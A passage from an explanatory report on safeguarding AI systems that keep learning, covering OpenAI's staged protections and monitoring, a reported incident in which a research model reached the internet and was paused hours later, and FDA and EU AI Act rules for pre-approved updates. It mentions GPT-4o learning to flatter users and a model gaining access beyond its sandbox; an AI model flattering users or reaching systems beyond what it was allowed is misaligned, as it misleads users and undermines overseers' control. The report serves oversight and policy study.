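The 35 seconds also start only when someone decides to intervene. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access through a configuration error. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but the work stopped only after another two and a half hours. Most of the delay came after detection, and a faster switch would not have removed the time people needed to decide. *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports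 that OpenAI now pauses a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

Control Room covers research, and the company uses other protections elsewhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The table follows 日本時事新聞's summary.

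| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers, with no live internet during training | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | Real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Trained behaviour, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Many kinds of users and tasks | Trained behaviour, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

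OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it believes trained behaviour is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm on its own. Later stages rely more on trained behaviour, because the model needs access to the systems that isolation would cut off in order to do useful work. That access also gives it more ways to cause harm. The reviews between stages are meant to justify the greater reliance on trained behaviour, but each review covers only the version of the model that passed it.

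### How far the cases can be trusted

These accounts show that certain failures happen outside the laboratory, and some accounts record how long people took to respond. They are weak evidence of how common the failures are. Tay and the GPT-4o update became public because millions of people could see the results, while people may never notice a less visible decline. Cursor chose which exploits to describe, and it had already fixed the ones it chose. The companies also diagnosed their own failures, mostly without publishing the data others would need to check the diagnosis.

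Companies rarely use comparison groups to check whether continued training has eroded a safety constraint, which is where such groups would matter most. OpenAI and Cursor both ran A/B tests, but these compared how much users liked or kept the output. To test a safety constraint, a company would have to give the same dangerous requests to the updated model and the frozen original. No such comparison appears in the accounts of Tay, GPT-4o or Composer.

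Operators cannot tell from a clean safety record which layer prevented harm, because a filter may be blocking an unsafe model's harmful outputs. They can find out only if they log what each layer blocked, and companies seldom publish such logs.

### Rules that ask for the changes in advance

If regulators require a new approval for every update to a product that keeps learning, useful improvements arrive late or never. But a single approval that covers all later versions gives little assurance about the one in use. To address this, the United States and the European Union both let manufacturers describe future changes in advance.

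The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices with a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends that the plan have three parts:

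1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. The method for developing, validating and releasing them. The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides this into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
3. An assessment of the modifications' benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

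Suppose a program examines photographs of skin for signs of cancer. Its plan might allow a version retrained on images from new cameras to go to clinics if it still detects at least 90% of cancers in a fixed set of test images. Using the program to choose treatments would fall outside the plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some changes still require a new application.

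Such a plan acts as an update constraint that people enforce. It limits which versions may reach patients but not the parameters themselves. Its strength depends on the test it specifies. If the fixed test images include few patients with dark skin, a version could become much worse for them and still pass. The guidance consists of recommendations, and manufacturers may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

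The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, addresses continued learning in two articles on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its own future inputs. Providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. For example, a hiring program that rejects most applicants from one college will collect almost no evidence about how those applicants would have performed. If the rejections were mistaken and the program trains on the people the company hired, it has little chance of correcting itself. Similarly, a shield that never gathers data about the actions it blocks has little chance of learning which ones it should have allowed.

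Article 43 normally requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. This rule resembles the FDA's plan, but it is binding law and covers many more kinds of product.

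The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk uses, and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer apply.

Both sets of rules work best when a manufacturer knows roughly what the system will learn, as with the skin program and its new cameras. Changes to an agent like Composer are much harder to describe in advance, because it updates all its weights every few hours in response to whatever users do. A provider of a similar product in a regulated field could define the permitted changes by their results, such as by requiring every version to pass the same safety tests. The provider would then have to anticipate how learning could go wrong when designing the tests. OpenAI, for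 example, had no test for flattery until after GPT-4o had learned it.
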